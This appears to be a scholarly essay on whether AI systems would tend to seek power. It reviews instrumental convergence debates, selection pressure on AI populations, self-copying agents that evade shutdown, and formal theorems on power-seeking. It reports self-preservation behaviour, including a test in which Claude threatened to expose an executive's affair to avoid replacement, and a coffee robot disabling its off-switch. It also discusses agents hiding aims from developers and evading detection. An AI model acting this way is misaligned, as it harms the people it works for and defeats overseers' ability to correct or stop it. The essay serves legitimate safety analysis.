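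How much a system loses by being general depends on how much its tasks have in common. Goldfeder and colleagues acknowledge that learning several tasks together can improve performance when the tasks share an underlying structure, but say it harms performance when they compete for the same capacity. They also accept that a broad system could match specialised systems if it had specialised parts. Designers have moved towards fewer and broader methods, although Kelly expected many AI systems, none of them general-purpose. Goldblum and colleagues describe how one type of neural network, the transformer, came to handle tasks in language, vision and other fields that had each required their own techniques.

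Kelly's better argument is against what he calls "thinkism", the belief that only a lack of intelligence holds back progress. Physicists a thousand times cleverer than today's would discover nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider to produce the data. Experiments on living cells take days, months or years, however clever the experimenter is. Simulations are faster only because they leave things out, and somebody still has to check them against the real thing. Kelly expects AI to speed up science considerably, but he claims that the speed of experiments will often determine how fast it progresses.

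Chollet also argues that intelligence has to develop together with its environment. Yudkowsky responds by asking how much experience an agent needs. An agent could need some experience without needing decades of it. In three days, DeepMind's program AlphaGo Zero learned to play Go far better than any human by playing against itself, without studying human games. But Go is unusually favourable to this kind of learning, because the program had the exact rules and could play an enormous number of games very quickly. Nobody can run a cell culture or an economy that way. For some tasks an agent could gain experience almost as easily as AlphaGo Zero did, but for others it would first have to build something comparable to a particle collider.

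### The skills and tools that control requires

Even if every mind is bad at some tasks, an agent could take over without being good at all of them. Remembering acorns and finding the longest route through a set of points have little to do with controlling banks, factories or armies. If an AI system were much better than people at planning, persuasion, engineering and breaking into computers, people would still be better at something, but that might not help them. Yudkowsky points out that humans, unlike octopuses, have nuclear weapons, even if one denies that humans are smarter in any absolute sense.

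An agent would not have to do everything itself. Someone who plays chess badly can still run Stockfish, and an AI system that knew little about proteins could run AlphaFold. A group of specialists directed by one agent could therefore be as formidable as a single general mind. Proponents of the niche view can still dispute whether a system with some of the skills that matter for control would have the others. For example, a system that writes excellent software might be poor at winning allies.

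Chollet argued from human history that problem-solving ability is not mainly a matter of brains. If it were, he wrote, people with exceptionally high IQs would solve problems that nobody else could and would take over the world, and they have not. Yudkowsky replied that all human brains have nearly the same design and size, so the differences between people reveal little about a machine that is much larger or faster. Even the smartest chimpanzee has never built a rocket, but it would be a mistake to infer that no human can. Yudkowsky's reply seems right. It removes one reason for thinking that extra intelligence brings little power, but it does not show how much power a better brain would bring.

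A general learner can also build tools that let it live and work where it otherwise could not. Humans cannot breathe on the Moon, but astronauts have walked there because other people worked out how to send air with them. An octopus, though well suited to the sea, could not have done this. Yudkowsky imagines an AI that could design proteins to order and use them to build its own molecular machinery, and asks why it would then need most of what the human economy produces. Such an agent would change its surroundings to suit its abilities.

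Chollet answers that tools belong to a civilisation. He argues that no individual could have built a Moon rocket, and that software is "just one cog in a bigger process" that limits how useful it can be. Yudkowsky replies that a chimpanzee is also one cog in a bigger process, the ecology of its forest, and that this did not stop a related species from building an economy. But humans took a very long time to do so, and the Moon landings show how hard it can be to leave a niche. The astronauts stayed for a few days at most, used supplies they had brought and depended throughout on factories and engineers on Earth. An AI system that still needed human power stations and chip factories would be similarly dependent.

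Tools let an agent extend the limits that the niche view describes, but the agent must learn how a new place works and make it habitable. This takes less effort as the agent's tools improve, and the effort may fall most steeply for an agent that can build the tools itself.

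## The case that the drive to expand comes from selection, not intelligence

The neuroscientist Tony Zador and Yann LeCun write in Scientific American's *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019) that intelligence itself "does not generate the drive for domination, any more than horns do". It is easy to assume otherwise because every highly intelligent creature that people have studied evolved by natural selection. Humans descend from often violent primates, among whom clever individuals could rise in rank and have more offspring. Since AI systems did not evolve this way, Zador and LeCun think such systems can be intelligent without any instinct for survival.

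Zador and LeCun draw their evidence from other intelligent animals. Female Asian elephants live in cooperative groups without a clear hierarchy, while the males often fight for dominance because only the strongest get to mate. Orangutans live mostly alone. The females do not seek dominance, and the males fight only occasionally, over females. They conclude that dominance has more to do with testosterone than with intelligence.

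Elephants are the better example because males and females are presumably about equally intelligent, so competition for mates can explain why the males fight for rank, but intelligence cannot. However, dominating other members of one's species is different from expanding, and a peaceful herd of elephants can still strip a forest of its leaves. Bostrom's argument is also about agents intelligent enough to work out how more resources would serve their goals, which orangutans may not be. The animals show that intelligence can exist without a desire for dominance, but Omohundro argued that a chess robot without that desire would still try to acquire resources.

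### The robot that fetches coffee

Stuart Russell, who co-wrote a leading AI textbook, made a similar point when LeCun posted the article on Facebook. *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* reproduces the exchange. Russell described a toy model of a robot whose only reward comes from fetching coffee. A human in the model might switch the robot off, and the robot has a button that switches off the human. However small the risk from the human, the robot's best plan includes pressing the button because, as Russell had earlier told Vanity Fair, a machine "can't fetch the coffee if it's dead". Like the chess robot, the coffee robot needs no survival instinct to press the button.

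Suppose the coffee is worth 1 and the human will switch the robot off with probability p. Leaving the human alone is then worth 1 − p and pressing the button is worth 1, so the robot should press whenever p is above zero. Zador objected that attacking people is dangerous, because they may retaliate or build other robots to protect themselves. If pressing the button has a probability r of losing the robot the coffee, it is worth only 1 − r, and the robot should press only if r is smaller than p. A robot with a 1 per cent chance of being shut down should not take a 5 per cent risk to prevent it. Russell replied that his result was about the model as he had defined it, in which the button carries no risk.

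LeCun accepted the logic but thought it would matter only if people were clever enough to build a superintelligent machine and foolish enough to give it such a goal without safeguards. He argued that the robot would have no reason to survive once it had delivered the coffee, and that designers could change a machine's goals when problems appeared, as Facebook had done when it stopped maximising clicks. Russell answered that the Facebook example proved his point, because its designers had given a very powerful system the wrong goal. Yoshua Bengio, another Turing Award winner, suggested that LeCun and Zador would be satisfied with a 99.9 per cent chance of fixing such problems, while Russell would not accept even a 0.1 per cent risk to human survival.

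The philosopher Maarten Boudry sides with LeCun in an essay for Human Progress. He proposes giving AI systems goals that apply only while they are running, along with a rule that any resistance to shutdown sets their reward to zero. A robot that reliably followed this rule would leave the human's switch alone. But developers train modern AI systems rather than writing their goals line by line, so a system might learn to obey the rule only when it expects someone to check. MIRI's comparison with the human taste for sweet food raises the same worry.

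LeCun also argued that instrumental goals must be much weaker than built-in ones, because otherwise orangutans would try to dominate each other. This doesn't follow, because an animal that finds its own food in the forest has little to gain from ruling its neighbours and so may have only a weak reason to try. Alex Turner, an AI researcher who blogs as TurnTrout, complains in *Review of Debate on Instrumental Convergence* that neither side addressed the right question, which was how likely it is that seeking power is an agent's best plan, or that training teaches an agent to seek it.

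### What training selects

The engineer Eric Drexler, best known for early work on nanotechnology, argues in *The Resource Frame* (revised in January 2026) that training does not teach a drive to expand by default. To train a neural network, engineers repeatedly adjust its parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, so that it makes fewer errors on a set of tasks. They choose its design and training data for the same purpose, and they do not measure the system's own survival.

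Evolution works on whole organisms. An animal inherits its genes from a line of ancestors going back billions of years, all of which lived long enough to reproduce. Survival therefore comes before everything else an animal does. An AI model does not have to keep itself going, because engineers can start it for one task, stop it, and start a copy the next day. Also, an animal that dies before reproducing passes on no genes, but training uses the errors of a half-trained network to improve it.

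Drexler accepts the arguments for instrumental convergence as "correct given their conditions". The main condition is that a system acts on final goals rather than merely reasoning about them. In his view, today's systems mostly apply their intelligence to a task when someone gives them one. Training a system to win a game does not in itself teach it to want to play.

He also describes how AI systems can acquire dangerous behaviour through imitation. Language models learn from text by people who want to go on living, seek power and make long-term plans, and they can imitate these people when a situation prompts it. Boudry uses this to explain a test in which Anthropic's model Claude, playing an email agent in a fictional company, threatened to reveal an executive's affair unless he cancelled plans to replace it. Drexler thinks that imitated habits depend on context and are easier to change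 than an animal's drives. That may help developers, but an imitated threat would harm the executive just as much as one that came from a drive.

Drexler's argument is weakest for agents trained on long projects. If an agent scores badly on a training task whenever something interrupts it, training will favour parameters that lead it to avoid interruptions, even though nobody set out to reward survival. Drexler acknowledges in a footnote that training by trial and reward can produce self-preserving behaviour, but he attributes this to design choices that developers can change.

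He also says he only has to show that some very capable systems can remain under control, while his opponents have to show that all of them would become dangerous. That answers the claim that takeover is inevitable, but whether AI systems would expand by default depends on which designs people build, and competition may affect that choice.

### The conditions for selection

Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, disputes the assumption that AI will escape natural selection. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, relies on three conditions set out by the biologist Richard Lewontin:

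1. Individuals differ from one another.
2. Later individuals resemble the earlier ones they derive from.
3. Some variants spread more than others.

Selection doesn't require genes or living things. Hendrycks applies it to web browsers. Internet Explorer lost its users to better browsers, and its replacement, Microsoft Edge, uses the same underlying technology as its rival Google Chrome.

AI systems already meet all three conditions. Companies offer many different models, which customers adapt with their own instructions and further training. Developers who train a new model from scratch still reuse designs, data and methods that worked before. Customers widely adopt some models, while developers retire others. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) describes a more direct case, the Darwin Gödel Machine, in which AI agents modify their own code, test the results and keep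 the successful changes for later generations.

Even a small advantage adds up. Suppose there are equal numbers of careful and ruthless agents, and that in each generation a careful agent leaves one copy while a ruthless one leaves 1.1 on average. After 50 generations the ruthless agents outnumber the careful ones by

1.1^50 ≈ 117 to 1

Fifty human generations take more than a thousand years, but Hendrycks expects that several AI generations could fit into a few minutes.

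Hendrycks thinks that the agents with this advantage will usually be selfish, meaning that they spread at the expense of others, whether or not they intend to. Male lions, for example, often kill cubs fathered by rivals, which makes the mothers ready to mate again sooner. Lions that cared for every cub would leave fewer of their own. Among AI systems, an agent with the rule "don't get caught breaking the law" has more options than one with the rule "don't break the law", because it can behave the same way most of the time and cheat when cheating is profitable. Its owner makes more money, and competitors copy the agent or go out of business. Hendrycks also expects competition to push companies and armies to hand decisions over to AI, which would make the agents harder to switch off.

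More options help an agent if nobody reacts to them. But people may refuse to hire an agent known to cheat, just as they may avoid a dishonest accountant. Selection favours the cheat only if customers don't notice the cheating, or don't mind it because it harms somebody else.

### Dogs, cats and chatbots

Boudry and his fellow philosopher Simon Friederich reply to Hendrycks in *The Selfish Machine* (2024). They agree that AI systems meet Lewontin's conditions, but point out that dogs do too. Dogs vary, pups resemble their parents, and some dogs have more pups than others. Yet most breeds are friendly to people, because humans have killed aggressive dogs or kept them from breeding. They argue that the conditions can hold whether or not someone is doing the selecting, and that selfishness tends to come from blind selection, where no one is.

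Biologists usually call animals domesticated if humans control their reproduction, and feral if they have escaped that control. House cats are only partly domesticated by this standard, since most of them choose their own mates. AI systems are so far fully domesticated. GPT-5 exists because people at OpenAI decided to build it, not because GPT-4 competed with other models in the wild. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026) predicts that humans will, at least at first, decide which families of AI systems receive computing power.

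Human choice can easily reverse a small advantage. If developers find and discard one in five of the ruthless agents' copies each generation, each ruthless agent leaves 0.88 copies instead of 1.1. After 50 generations, the careful agents outnumber the ruthless ones by about 600 to 1.

This works only if the developers can recognise ruthlessness. Boudry and Friederich consider an agent that understands what its developers are looking for and hides its real aims. They answer that only an already selfish agent would do this, so deception cannot explain where the selfishness came from. That is true of deliberate deception, but selection does not require intent. If developers remove only the bad behaviour they can detect, the rest will remain and may spread. A little selfishness could also come from imitating humans, and selection would then only have to preserve it.

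Companies can compete without making their products more dangerous. Air travel and nuclear power both became safer over the decades while airlines and power companies competed. After the 1988 bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie revealed serious security failures, legal settlements contributed to the airline's bankruptcy. Breeders also do not need to understand exactly how the organisms they breed work. People tamed dogs long before anyone knew about DNA, though breeding without such knowledge also caused accidents, such as poisonous potato varieties.

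However, an air crash is hard to miss, and engineers know most of the ways a reactor can fail. AI systems do such varied work that they could fail in many more ways, as Boudry and Friederich acknowledge. They also warn that "domesticated" does not mean "safe", because an army could breed AI systems to be lethal. In addition, nobody bred dogs to be better than their owners at solving problems, whereas AI companies select for that ability above almost everything else.

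Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that truly blind selection among superintelligent machines would be very dangerous, and they would expect evolved aliens to be about as selfish as humans. They borrow an example from the computer scientist Pedro Domingos, who imagines an army walling off a huge area in which millions of robots fight for control of a factory. The winners use the factory to make more robots like themselves.

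*Evolvable AI* (2026), by the biologists and AI researchers Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, makes a similar distinction between "breeder" scenarios, in which humans control reproduction, and "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises in an open environment. Boudry notes in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* that it is the same as his own. Both sides therefore think feral AI would be dangerous, but they disagree about how likely AI is to become feral.

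### Agents that copy themselves

One kind of AI system could escape much more easily than a large model. *Personality Self-Replicators*, an essay from March 2026, discusses agents that run on the free software OpenClaw and rely on a language model on some company's computers for their thinking. A handful of text files, about 50 kilobytes in all, describe an agent's personality and goals and distinguish it from other agents. A large model can be more than a million times that size. To copy itself, an agent has to rent a server, install OpenClaw, upload its files and start the new copy. It doesn't have to steal the model, because the copy can use the same company's service. *Persona Self-Replication Experiment* describes a laboratory test of a related kind of copying.

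Some servers are free, and an agent could pay for others by doing odd jobs, selling crypto tokens or running scams. If agents edit their files as they make copies, they will vary, pass on their changes and differ in how widely they spread, even if no human chooses among them.

Some people expect such agents to fill any niche that can support them. Copies cost so little to make that the agents could multiply as weeds do, producing many offspring and putting few resources into each, until they had used up the free servers and the easy ways to make money. An agent could also figure out what changes would help it work better and launch a copy with them. Its descendants would then spread into neighbouring niches, perhaps from scams into freelance work. On this view, the first successful family of agents might leave little room for later ones.

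A niche may be small, though, and many families of organisms have died out. These agents must earn enough to pay for their servers and model use, and the companies that run the models can refuse to serve them. Since honest trade makes up far more of the economy than theft, most of the survivors might be agents that people were glad to do business with. But they could still be feral, because an agent's customers don't control how often it copies itself.

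Whether self-copying AI agents spread depends on how quickly people shut them down. Suppose an agent makes a copy every ten days on average. If hosting companies find and delete each agent after about five days, it leaves half a copy on average and the population dies out. If agents last 30 days, each leaves three copies on average, so every generation is three times as large as the last. A change that made agents harder to find could therefore turn a shrinking population into a growing one. Selection would favour agents that are harder to find, even if no agent cared about survival.

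*Personality Self-Replicators* compares this threat to computer viruses and calls it unlikely to endanger humanity. But viruses can be hard to eradicate. In 2021, police in eight countries made arrests and seized the servers behind a malicious program called Emotet, and within a year it was spreading again. Feral agents would become harder to stop as freely available models improved, because an agent that ran its own model would not depend on a company that could cut it off.

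### Machines that reshape their surroundings

A longer-term argument, substrate-needs convergence, concerns machines that can make and replace all their own parts. People need air, water and mild temperatures, while machines might last longer in cold, dry air without oxygen, which rusts metal. Everything machines do has side effects, such as heat, waste and changes to the land. When a side effect happens to help the machines that produce it last or multiply, those machines become more common. According to this argument, the machines would eventually change the earth to suit their hardware, and humans would be unable to live on it.

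Supporters of this argument think it applies no matter how friendly the first machines are. A control system can measure, predict and correct only a few of its effects on the world, while selection acts on every effect that helps the machines persist. They conclude that no amount of intelligence would let the machines control their own evolution.

One critic offers cattle in India as a counterexample. Most Hindus do not eat beef, even though it is available. If a human society can restrain itself this way, a society of machines might too. The reply is that Hinduism is only about 4,000 years old, a very short time in evolution, and that people and cattle need much the same surroundings. Nearly every machine would also have to show restraint, because a few that did not could keep growing at everyone else's expense.

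The reply gives good reasons to doubt the comparison with cattle, but the claim that control must fail is still unproven. A controller can work without tracking every effect, just as a thermostat can keep a room at 20 degrees without following each molecule of air. Machines that valued human life could monitor oxygen and temperature and stop whatever was changing them. This would be hardest if the monitoring machines were evolving, since those that neglected the job would have more resources for making copies.

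### What keeps selection domestic

An AI population stays domesticated only while humans decide which systems multiply and remove the dangerous ones. Self-copying agents could end that control suddenly, but people might also be tempted to give it up gradually because it costs money.

*The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) treats the checking of AI systems as a public good, which benefits even those who do not pay for it. For example, ten companies could each spend 3 on checking their own systems, and each company that did so would make all ten better off by 1. If they all checked, each would receive 10 and spend 3, a gain of 7. If none did, each would gain nothing. But any one company that stopped would save 3 and lose only 1, so all of them would be tempted to stop. A fine of more than 2 for skipping the checks would remove the temptation.

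According to the Hungarian research network HUN-REN, Müller and his co-authors recommend a stricter approach, with absolute, centralised human control over the reproduction of AI systems. Without that control, whether deception spreads depends largely on what developers do when a popular model turns out to deceive people. If they withdraw it and don't base the next model on it, they are selecting against deception, much as dog breeders select against unwanted traits. If they keep it because it makes money, deception can spread even though humans still approve every release.

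AI systems could also breed their own successors. Boudry and Friederich doubt that a superintelligence would leave its own development to blind evolution when it could plan it. Lo and Zhao model agents that produce several variants of themselves, test them and keep the best. When the agents learn well enough, they adapt faster than a population that relies on natural selection to spread the right behaviour. But if their test measures the wrong thing, trying more variants only brings them to the wrong behaviour sooner. An AI system that tested its successors solely on how much computing power they acquired could therefore breed them to expand without any blind selection.

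## Whether power serves most goals: the formal results

An AI system that never went through blind selection might still gather power if power would help it achieve whatever goals it had. Bostrom thought power would help with a wide range of final goals, but he did not try to measure the range. Several researchers have since tried to measure it mathematically. They set up a simplified world, consider all the goals an agent could have in it, and work out how many of those goals are best served by staying switched on, keeping options open or taking resources. Their critics mostly accept the proofs, but doubt that the goals of real AI systems resemble goals picked at random.

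### Counting the goals that favour staying on

Alex Turner, who complained that LeCun and Russell had debated the wrong question, set out a theory about the right one with Smith and colleagues in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (2019). The paper uses a Markov decision process, which works like a one-player board game with a finite number of states as its squares. In each state the agent chooses an action, which moves it to another state, sometimes with an element of chance. A reward function represents the agent's goal by giving each state a number. A policy is a rule for what to do in each state, and an optimal policy collects as much reward as possible over time. The paper uses optimal policies to represent highly intelligent agents.

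Suppose a robot is at a fork in a corridor. If it turns left, its owner switches it off for good. If it turns right, it can choose room A, B or C and stay there forever. That makes four possible end states, and only the end state matters in the long run. Nobody knows the robot's goal, so let the reward for each end state be an independent random number between 0 and 1.

The power of a state is the reward that an agent could expect to achieve from there, averaged over all the goals it might have. "Off" offers a single random number, which averages 1/2. From the hall, the robot can pick the best of three random numbers, which averages 3/4. The best of n such numbers averages n/(n + 1), so a hall with nine doors would have power 9/10. The full definition is:

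POWER(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

Here V*(s, γ) is the total reward that the best policy collects starting from state s, γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less, and E is the average over possible reward functions. Turner and colleagues subtract R(s), the reward for state s, because the agent is already there and can't change it. The fraction at the front converts the total into roughly the reward per step. Without it, the total would grow without limit as γ approached 1.

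The hall's greater power doesn't by itself determine which way the robot will turn. The robot should turn left only if "off" has the highest of the four rewards, which happens one time in four, however the random numbers are spread. Any four different rewards, such as 10, 6, 3 and 1, can be assigned to the four end states in 24 ways, and only 6 of those give the highest one to "off". In the other 18, the robot should turn right.

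Turner and colleagues prove a general version by pairing up reward functions. If a reward function makes it best to turn left, swapping the rewards for "off" and room A produces one that makes it best to turn right, so the functions that make left best cannot outnumber those that make right best. The same argument works whenever the futures on one side include a relabelled copy of the futures on the other. The hall meets this condition because renaming room A "off" gives a copy of the future on the left. The side with more futures is then at least as good under half or more of the relabellings, which is what Turner and colleagues mean when they write that "most" reward functions favour it.

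Turner and Prasad Tadepalli's sequel, *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), proves that the guaranteed share rises above half as the larger side contains more copies of the smaller one. For one small environment, it raises the proportion of relabellings that favour avoiding shutdown from at least half to at least three-quarters. In the video game Pac-Man, a player who runs into a ghost can reach only "game over", while a player who stays alive can still reach thousands of long-run outcomes. The sequel suggests that perhaps only one reward function in a million would make it best to die immediately.

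These results are about states that an agent can never leave. A robot loses little if its owner switches it off every night and on again every morning. Seeking power in this sense can also be harmless. Turner and colleagues expect an optimal robot in a room with a vase not to smash the vase straight away, because doing so would leave the robot fewer options.

The more powerful option is also not always the best one. In one of their examples, a direct route leads to two end states, and a detour gives access to those two plus one more. The detour has power 3/4 and the direct route 2/3, but the detour is the better choice only one time in three, because the best end state is usually one the agent can reach directly.

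An agent's power also depends on what it knows. It would be odd to say that a person has the power to win the lottery just because some policy picks the winning ticket. Turner and colleagues illustrate this with an environment that has five end states, two of which the agent can reach only by finding one exact action among an astronomical number. With uniform random rewards, and starting from the same position, an agent that knows nothing and acts at random has power 1/2, one that has discovered the other three end states has power 3/4, and one that knows everything has power 5/6.

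This gives intelligence a definite role in the expansion view, because an agent that understands its surroundings better can get more out of them. It also supports part of the niche view, because the best position for one agent may be a poor one for another with different abilities. In the same example, one side has two easy end states, and the other has one easy end state and two hidden ones. An agent that cannot find the hidden actions has more power on the first side, while an agent that knows everything has more on the second.

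None of these theorems is about gathering resources. Turner and colleagues only conjecture that agents that care enough about the future would tend to accumulate resources "to the detriment of any other agents in the environment". They also warn that they have not proved that superintelligent AI would seek power.

### Four ways to have more power

Tarsney makes weaker assumptions. His agent moves through a finite tree of choices and chance events and values only the final outcome. He treats power as the ability to bring about a wide range of probabilities over outcomes, and he defines four ways in which one range can be wider than another.

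Imagine an agent that can influence which building a town puts up: a school, a library or a theatre. Suppose one position lets it choose between the school and the library, and another lets it choose any of the three. The second position offers everything the first does and more. An agent that likes the theatre best will choose it. Any other agent can get its favourite either way, so it picks a position at random. If each building is equally likely to be the favourite, the agent takes the more powerful position with probability

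1/3 + (2/3 × 1/2) = 2/3

That is more than half, which is enough for strict convergence.

Now suppose that a small budget gives the agent's preferred building a 60 per cent chance and the other two 20 per cent each, while a large budget makes the chances 70, 15 and 15. The large budget is better for any agent that isn't indifferent between all three buildings. Tarsney describes this as an expansion of the agent's possibilities in every direction, and proves that practically every random agent will choose it. Such an agent will even take risks to get the large budget. If it values only the school, the small budget is worth 0.6 to it and the large one 0.7, so to get the large budget it should accept any risk below one in seven of ending up with no chance of a school.

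Many of the goals on Bostrom's list fit one of these two patterns. A living agent can do nothing, as a dead one does, but it can also do other things. An agent given free information can ignore it. Money, energy and computing power come closest to expanding an agent's options in every direction, since they help with almost any project. Tarsney admits that this is an idealisation, because real choices nearly always involve giving something up.

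He therefore also considers options that have a wider range only after the outcomes are relabelled, as Turner and colleagues do. Suppose one option is a gamble that gives outcomes A, B and C with chances of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. The alternative is a choice between two gambles, one with chances of 1/3, 1/2 and 1/6 and the other with 1/6, 2/3 and 1/6. If A and B swap names, the alternative contains the original gamble and one more. But C has the same chance in every gamble, so an agent that prefers A to B will take the single gamble, and an agent that prefers B to A will take the alternative. Those two preferences are equally likely, so the extra gamble doesn't make an agent more likely to take the alternative.

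Tarsney's results for the four kinds of power are:

| The more powerful option offers | At least as likely to be chosen (weak) | More likely to be chosen (strict) | Practically certain to be chosen (absolute) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything the other does, and more | Yes | Yes | No |
| More than the other in every direction | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A relabelled copy of everything the other does, and more | Yes | No | No |
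| More in every direction than a relabelled copy of the other | Yes | Yes | No |

Many pairs of options do not fit any row of the table. Tarsney proves that no definition of power could rank every pair and still predict which option a random agent is more likely to choose. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. A shield lets the agent rule out any one of them, leaving the others with a chance of 1/3 each. A magnet lets it raise the chance of any one to 1/2, leaving the others with 1/6 each. An agent that values three outcomes at 1 and the fourth at 0 gets an expected value of 1 from the shield and 5/6 from the magnet. An agent that values one outcome at 1 and the rest at 0 gets 1/3 from the shield and 1/2 from the magnet. Which device gives more useful power therefore depends on the agent's goals.

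This problem matters less if an agent could obtain absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. Nothing could be better for an expected-utility maximiser, whatever it wants, and the ability to bring about nearly any outcome with near certainty is almost as good. How much an agent would risk for such power depends on how well it expects to do without seeking it. If its best outcome is worth 1 and a failed bid for power is worth 0, an agent that expects 0.2 without seeking power should accept up to an 80 per cent chance of failure, but one that expects 0.9 should accept no more than 10 per cent.

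Tarsney concludes that convergence predicts more about a superhuman agent with a good chance of near-absolute power than about an agent in a crowded world like ours, where even the most powerful people cannot hope for that much power. The prediction is therefore strongest in the situation that worries Bostrom. But whether an AI system could ever be in that situation depends on its abilities and its rivals, and the theorem makes no assumptions about either.

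Power need not come at anyone else's expense either. In Tarsney's example, a group of extremely deferential friends order a pizza together. Any of them could get any topping by asking for it, so each has absolute power over the pizza. The friends would start to limit each other's power only if they wanted different toppings and stopped giving way. Humans and an AI system with unrelated goals are more likely to be in that position, but this is an extra assumption.

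### Why Gallow finds so little convergence

In *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow starts from similar assumptions and concludes that the convergence thesis is "mostly false". Gallow imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia, whose desires are sampled at random from all possible desires. No outcome is more likely to please her than any other, and knowing how much she likes one doesn't help predict how much she likes another. For any two acts, Sia is then exactly as likely to prefer the first as the second, even if one of them is taking over the world.

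That is consistent with Turner's theorem, as the robot at the fork shows. "Off" is as likely to beat room A as to lose to it. Turning right is usually better only because it leads to three rooms, any of which could be the best outcome. Gallow finds the same pattern in a game called Take or Wait. Each day, Sia can take that day's prize, which ends the game, or wait for the next. If there are ten prizes, the first has only a one in ten chance of being her favourite, so she will usually wait. Gallow therefore accepts that random desires produce a bias towards choices that allow more choices later.

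Gallow also finds that Sia will tend to leave less to chance. If an act could lead to many different outcomes, its expected value averages the good ones with the bad and is usually middling. An act with only one possible outcome is more often the best available, and also more often the worst. The effect can be modest, as in Gallow's example of three acts that Sia would choose about 38, 33 and 29 per cent of the time.

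The third bias is towards keeping her present desires. Suppose Sia can either keep them and later choose between prizes a and b, or change them in a way that will certainly make her choose a. She might care about the change itself, so there are three possible results: a with her old desires, b with her old desires, and a with new ones. If her liking for each is an independent draw from the same distribution, the best result is one of the two in which she keeps her desires two times in three. Goal preservation is the only item on Bostrom's list that Gallow confirms, but Helena Ward and Jen Semler argue in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* that instrumental rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals.

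Gallow does not think these biases amount to seeking survival or power. Sia might be offered a choice between a safe option that ends the game and a round of Russian roulette, with the same offer again if she survives. Many plans begin with roulette and only one begins with the safe option, so the bias towards later choices pushes her to pull the trigger. The example shows that having more choices is different from surviving, but it works only because the safe option leads to no further choices. In ordinary life, an agent that stays alive has many more choices ahead of it than one that dies, so having more choices usually does mean surviving.

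The case for doubting that Sia would exterminate humanity is better. Gallow points out that other people tend to force decisions on an agent, so a world without them might contain fewer choices. Trying to wipe them out could also leave a lot to chance, because success would depend on how they responded. Even if one act is more likely than another, both may be unlikely. A person picking a number between one and a billion is more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but will probably say neither.

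Some of the disagreement comes from what each model allows an agent to care about. Turner's robot cares only about the states it visits, while Sia may also care about how she gets what she wants. If she loves calculating digits of π, she may not want to interrupt her calculations to seize more computers, even if they would let her calculate faster later. And if her only goal is to bring somebody a quart of milk as soon as possible, hoarding resources will delay the delivery.

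Gallow adds that it is a mistake to conclude that a superintelligence will acquire resources because doing so will be cheap for it. A cost is something an agent doesn't want, so nobody can know what is cheap for Sia without knowing her desires. This is correct, but some costs depend less on an agent's particular desires. A system that learns to do in an hour what used to take it a year gives up less of whatever else it could have done with the time.

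In an online discussion of an earlier draft, Gallow asked critics who disliked this way of picking desires to name a better one. The request is fair because "most goals" means nothing until someone explains how to count them. Critics could also respond by looking at how AI systems actually get their goals, instead of picking goals at random.

### From useful to catastrophic

Thorstad says an argument for catastrophe must establish three claims: Goal Realization (power and similar things would help achieve a wide range of goals), Goal Pursuit (a wide range of agents would probably pursue these things) and Catastrophic Goal Pursuit (these agents would pursue them far enough that success would permanently disempower humanity). In *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, Sharadin thinks even the first claim is incomplete without an account of what it means to "promote" a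 goal.

Thorstad objects that Turner's theorem addresses the wrong claim. It concerns whether agents avoid shutdown, which they can do without taking over. Resistance to shutdown would explain why an AI system's takeover attempt was hard to stop, but not why the system made the attempt.

Turner and colleagues would probably have to concede this, since they offer only a conjecture about resources. Tarsney's theorem about all-purpose resources partly fills the gap, but it doesn't establish how many resources an agent would collect. The two claims are also linked more directly, because an agent that wants to stay on has a reason to weaken anyone who might switch it off, as Russell's coffee robot did. How far it would go depends on how big a threat they are and what it risks by acting against them.

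Thorstad's next objection is that if counting states worked, designers could use it to make AI systems safe. They could replace the single "off" state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states that an agent can move around in but never leave. In each state, it might only count sheep. Suppose the robot's right turn still leads to three rooms, but its left turn now leads to 97 states in Dreamland. With independent random rewards, the best of the 100 end states is in Dreamland 97 per cent of the time. The robot will usually go there and stay, and its owner will be as safe as if it were off.

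If this worked, it would be an easy solution to the danger. If it didn't, the reason must be that any sensible agent would regard the sheep-counting states as much the same. But then we can predict little about what an agent will do from the number of states, and Turner's argument about shutdown fails too.

The second alternative seems right, because real goals are usually about features of the world and not about individual states. A system that values paperclips will score all 97 states in Dreamland zero, since none of them contains a paperclip. The count also depends on how finely the world is divided into states, much as Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence depends on the choice of programming language. But Dreamland doesn't weaken the informal argument about the chess robot. The paperclip system gets nothing from being off either, and if room B contains a wire-bending machine, it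 will turn right. Staying on is useful for a goal like this because of what the rooms contain, regardless of how many there are.

Thorstad's third objection is to relabelling itself. Thorstad would much rather help an old lady across the street than rob her. Someone with those two values swapped would much rather rob her. If we add blackmail and murder as options, three-quarters of the ways to rearrange the four values make a crime the best option. This is the same fraction as for the robot at the fork, but it doesn't mean that Thorstad had a three-in-four chance of becoming a criminal, because Thorstad's values came from learning and upbringing, which don't shuffle values at random.

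### How training differs from a random draw

Thorstad's point about the old lady also applies to AI systems, because nobody trains a system by picking its goals at random. A result that averages over every possible goal therefore has the same weakness as the no-free-lunch argument for the niche view, which gave equal weight to every possible world although the actual world is full of patterns. Anyone who rejects that argument for this reason should be just as wary of the average over goals.

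Turner and colleagues acknowledge that some relabellings are more likely than others and that designers usually try to specify a good reward function. They reply that it may be hard to find a reward function that does not encourage harmful power-seeking. Tarsney likewise does not argue that the goals of real AI systems will be anything like random, and allows that those goals might predictably make the systems uninterested in power. Thorstad objects that a theorem that assumes almost nothing about designers can show only that they need to use some judgement.

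*The Veto Variable* (2026) describes a 2023 result by Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar, who narrowed the range of goals to those compatible with an agent's training. They argue that an agent that learns one of these goals is likely to avoid shutdown in a new situation. Restricting the goals this way is closer to how developers make AI systems, because they can reward an agent only for what happens during training. If nobody tried to shut the agent down then, its training did not directly settle how it would react to an attempt.

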